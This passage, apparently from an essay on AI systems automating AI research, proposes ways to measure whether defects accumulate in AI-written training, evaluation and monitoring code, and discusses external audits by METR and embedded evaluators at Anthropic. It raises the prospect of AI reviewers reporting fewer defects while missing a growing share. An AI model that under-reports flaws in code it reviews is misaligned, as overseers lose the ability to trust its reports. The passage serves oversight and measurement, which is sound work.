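Three measurements would help to decide whether defects are multiplying:

- To estimate *c*, a company could put real past defects back into copies of its training, evaluation and monitoring code, then record how many each new model finds.
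- To estimate *f*, it could train small models with and without a known defect and compare how well they write and review code.
- To check the total, experts could closely inspect a random sample of this code in every generation, using methods that don't depend on the company's own models.

If *c* stays well above *f* as models improve, better detection is having the larger effect. If the experts find more defects in each generation while the AI reviewers report fewer, the reviewers are probably missing a growing share.

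Only the companies have the code and records needed to estimate the hidden defects in their code. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that there isn't enough evidence to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. Anthropic's errors are known partly because it was willing to publish them, so they don't show that its code is worse than other companies'.

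Giving outsiders access can change the conclusions about risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators could check a random sample of training and evaluation code themselves and, if Anthropic allows it, publish what they find.
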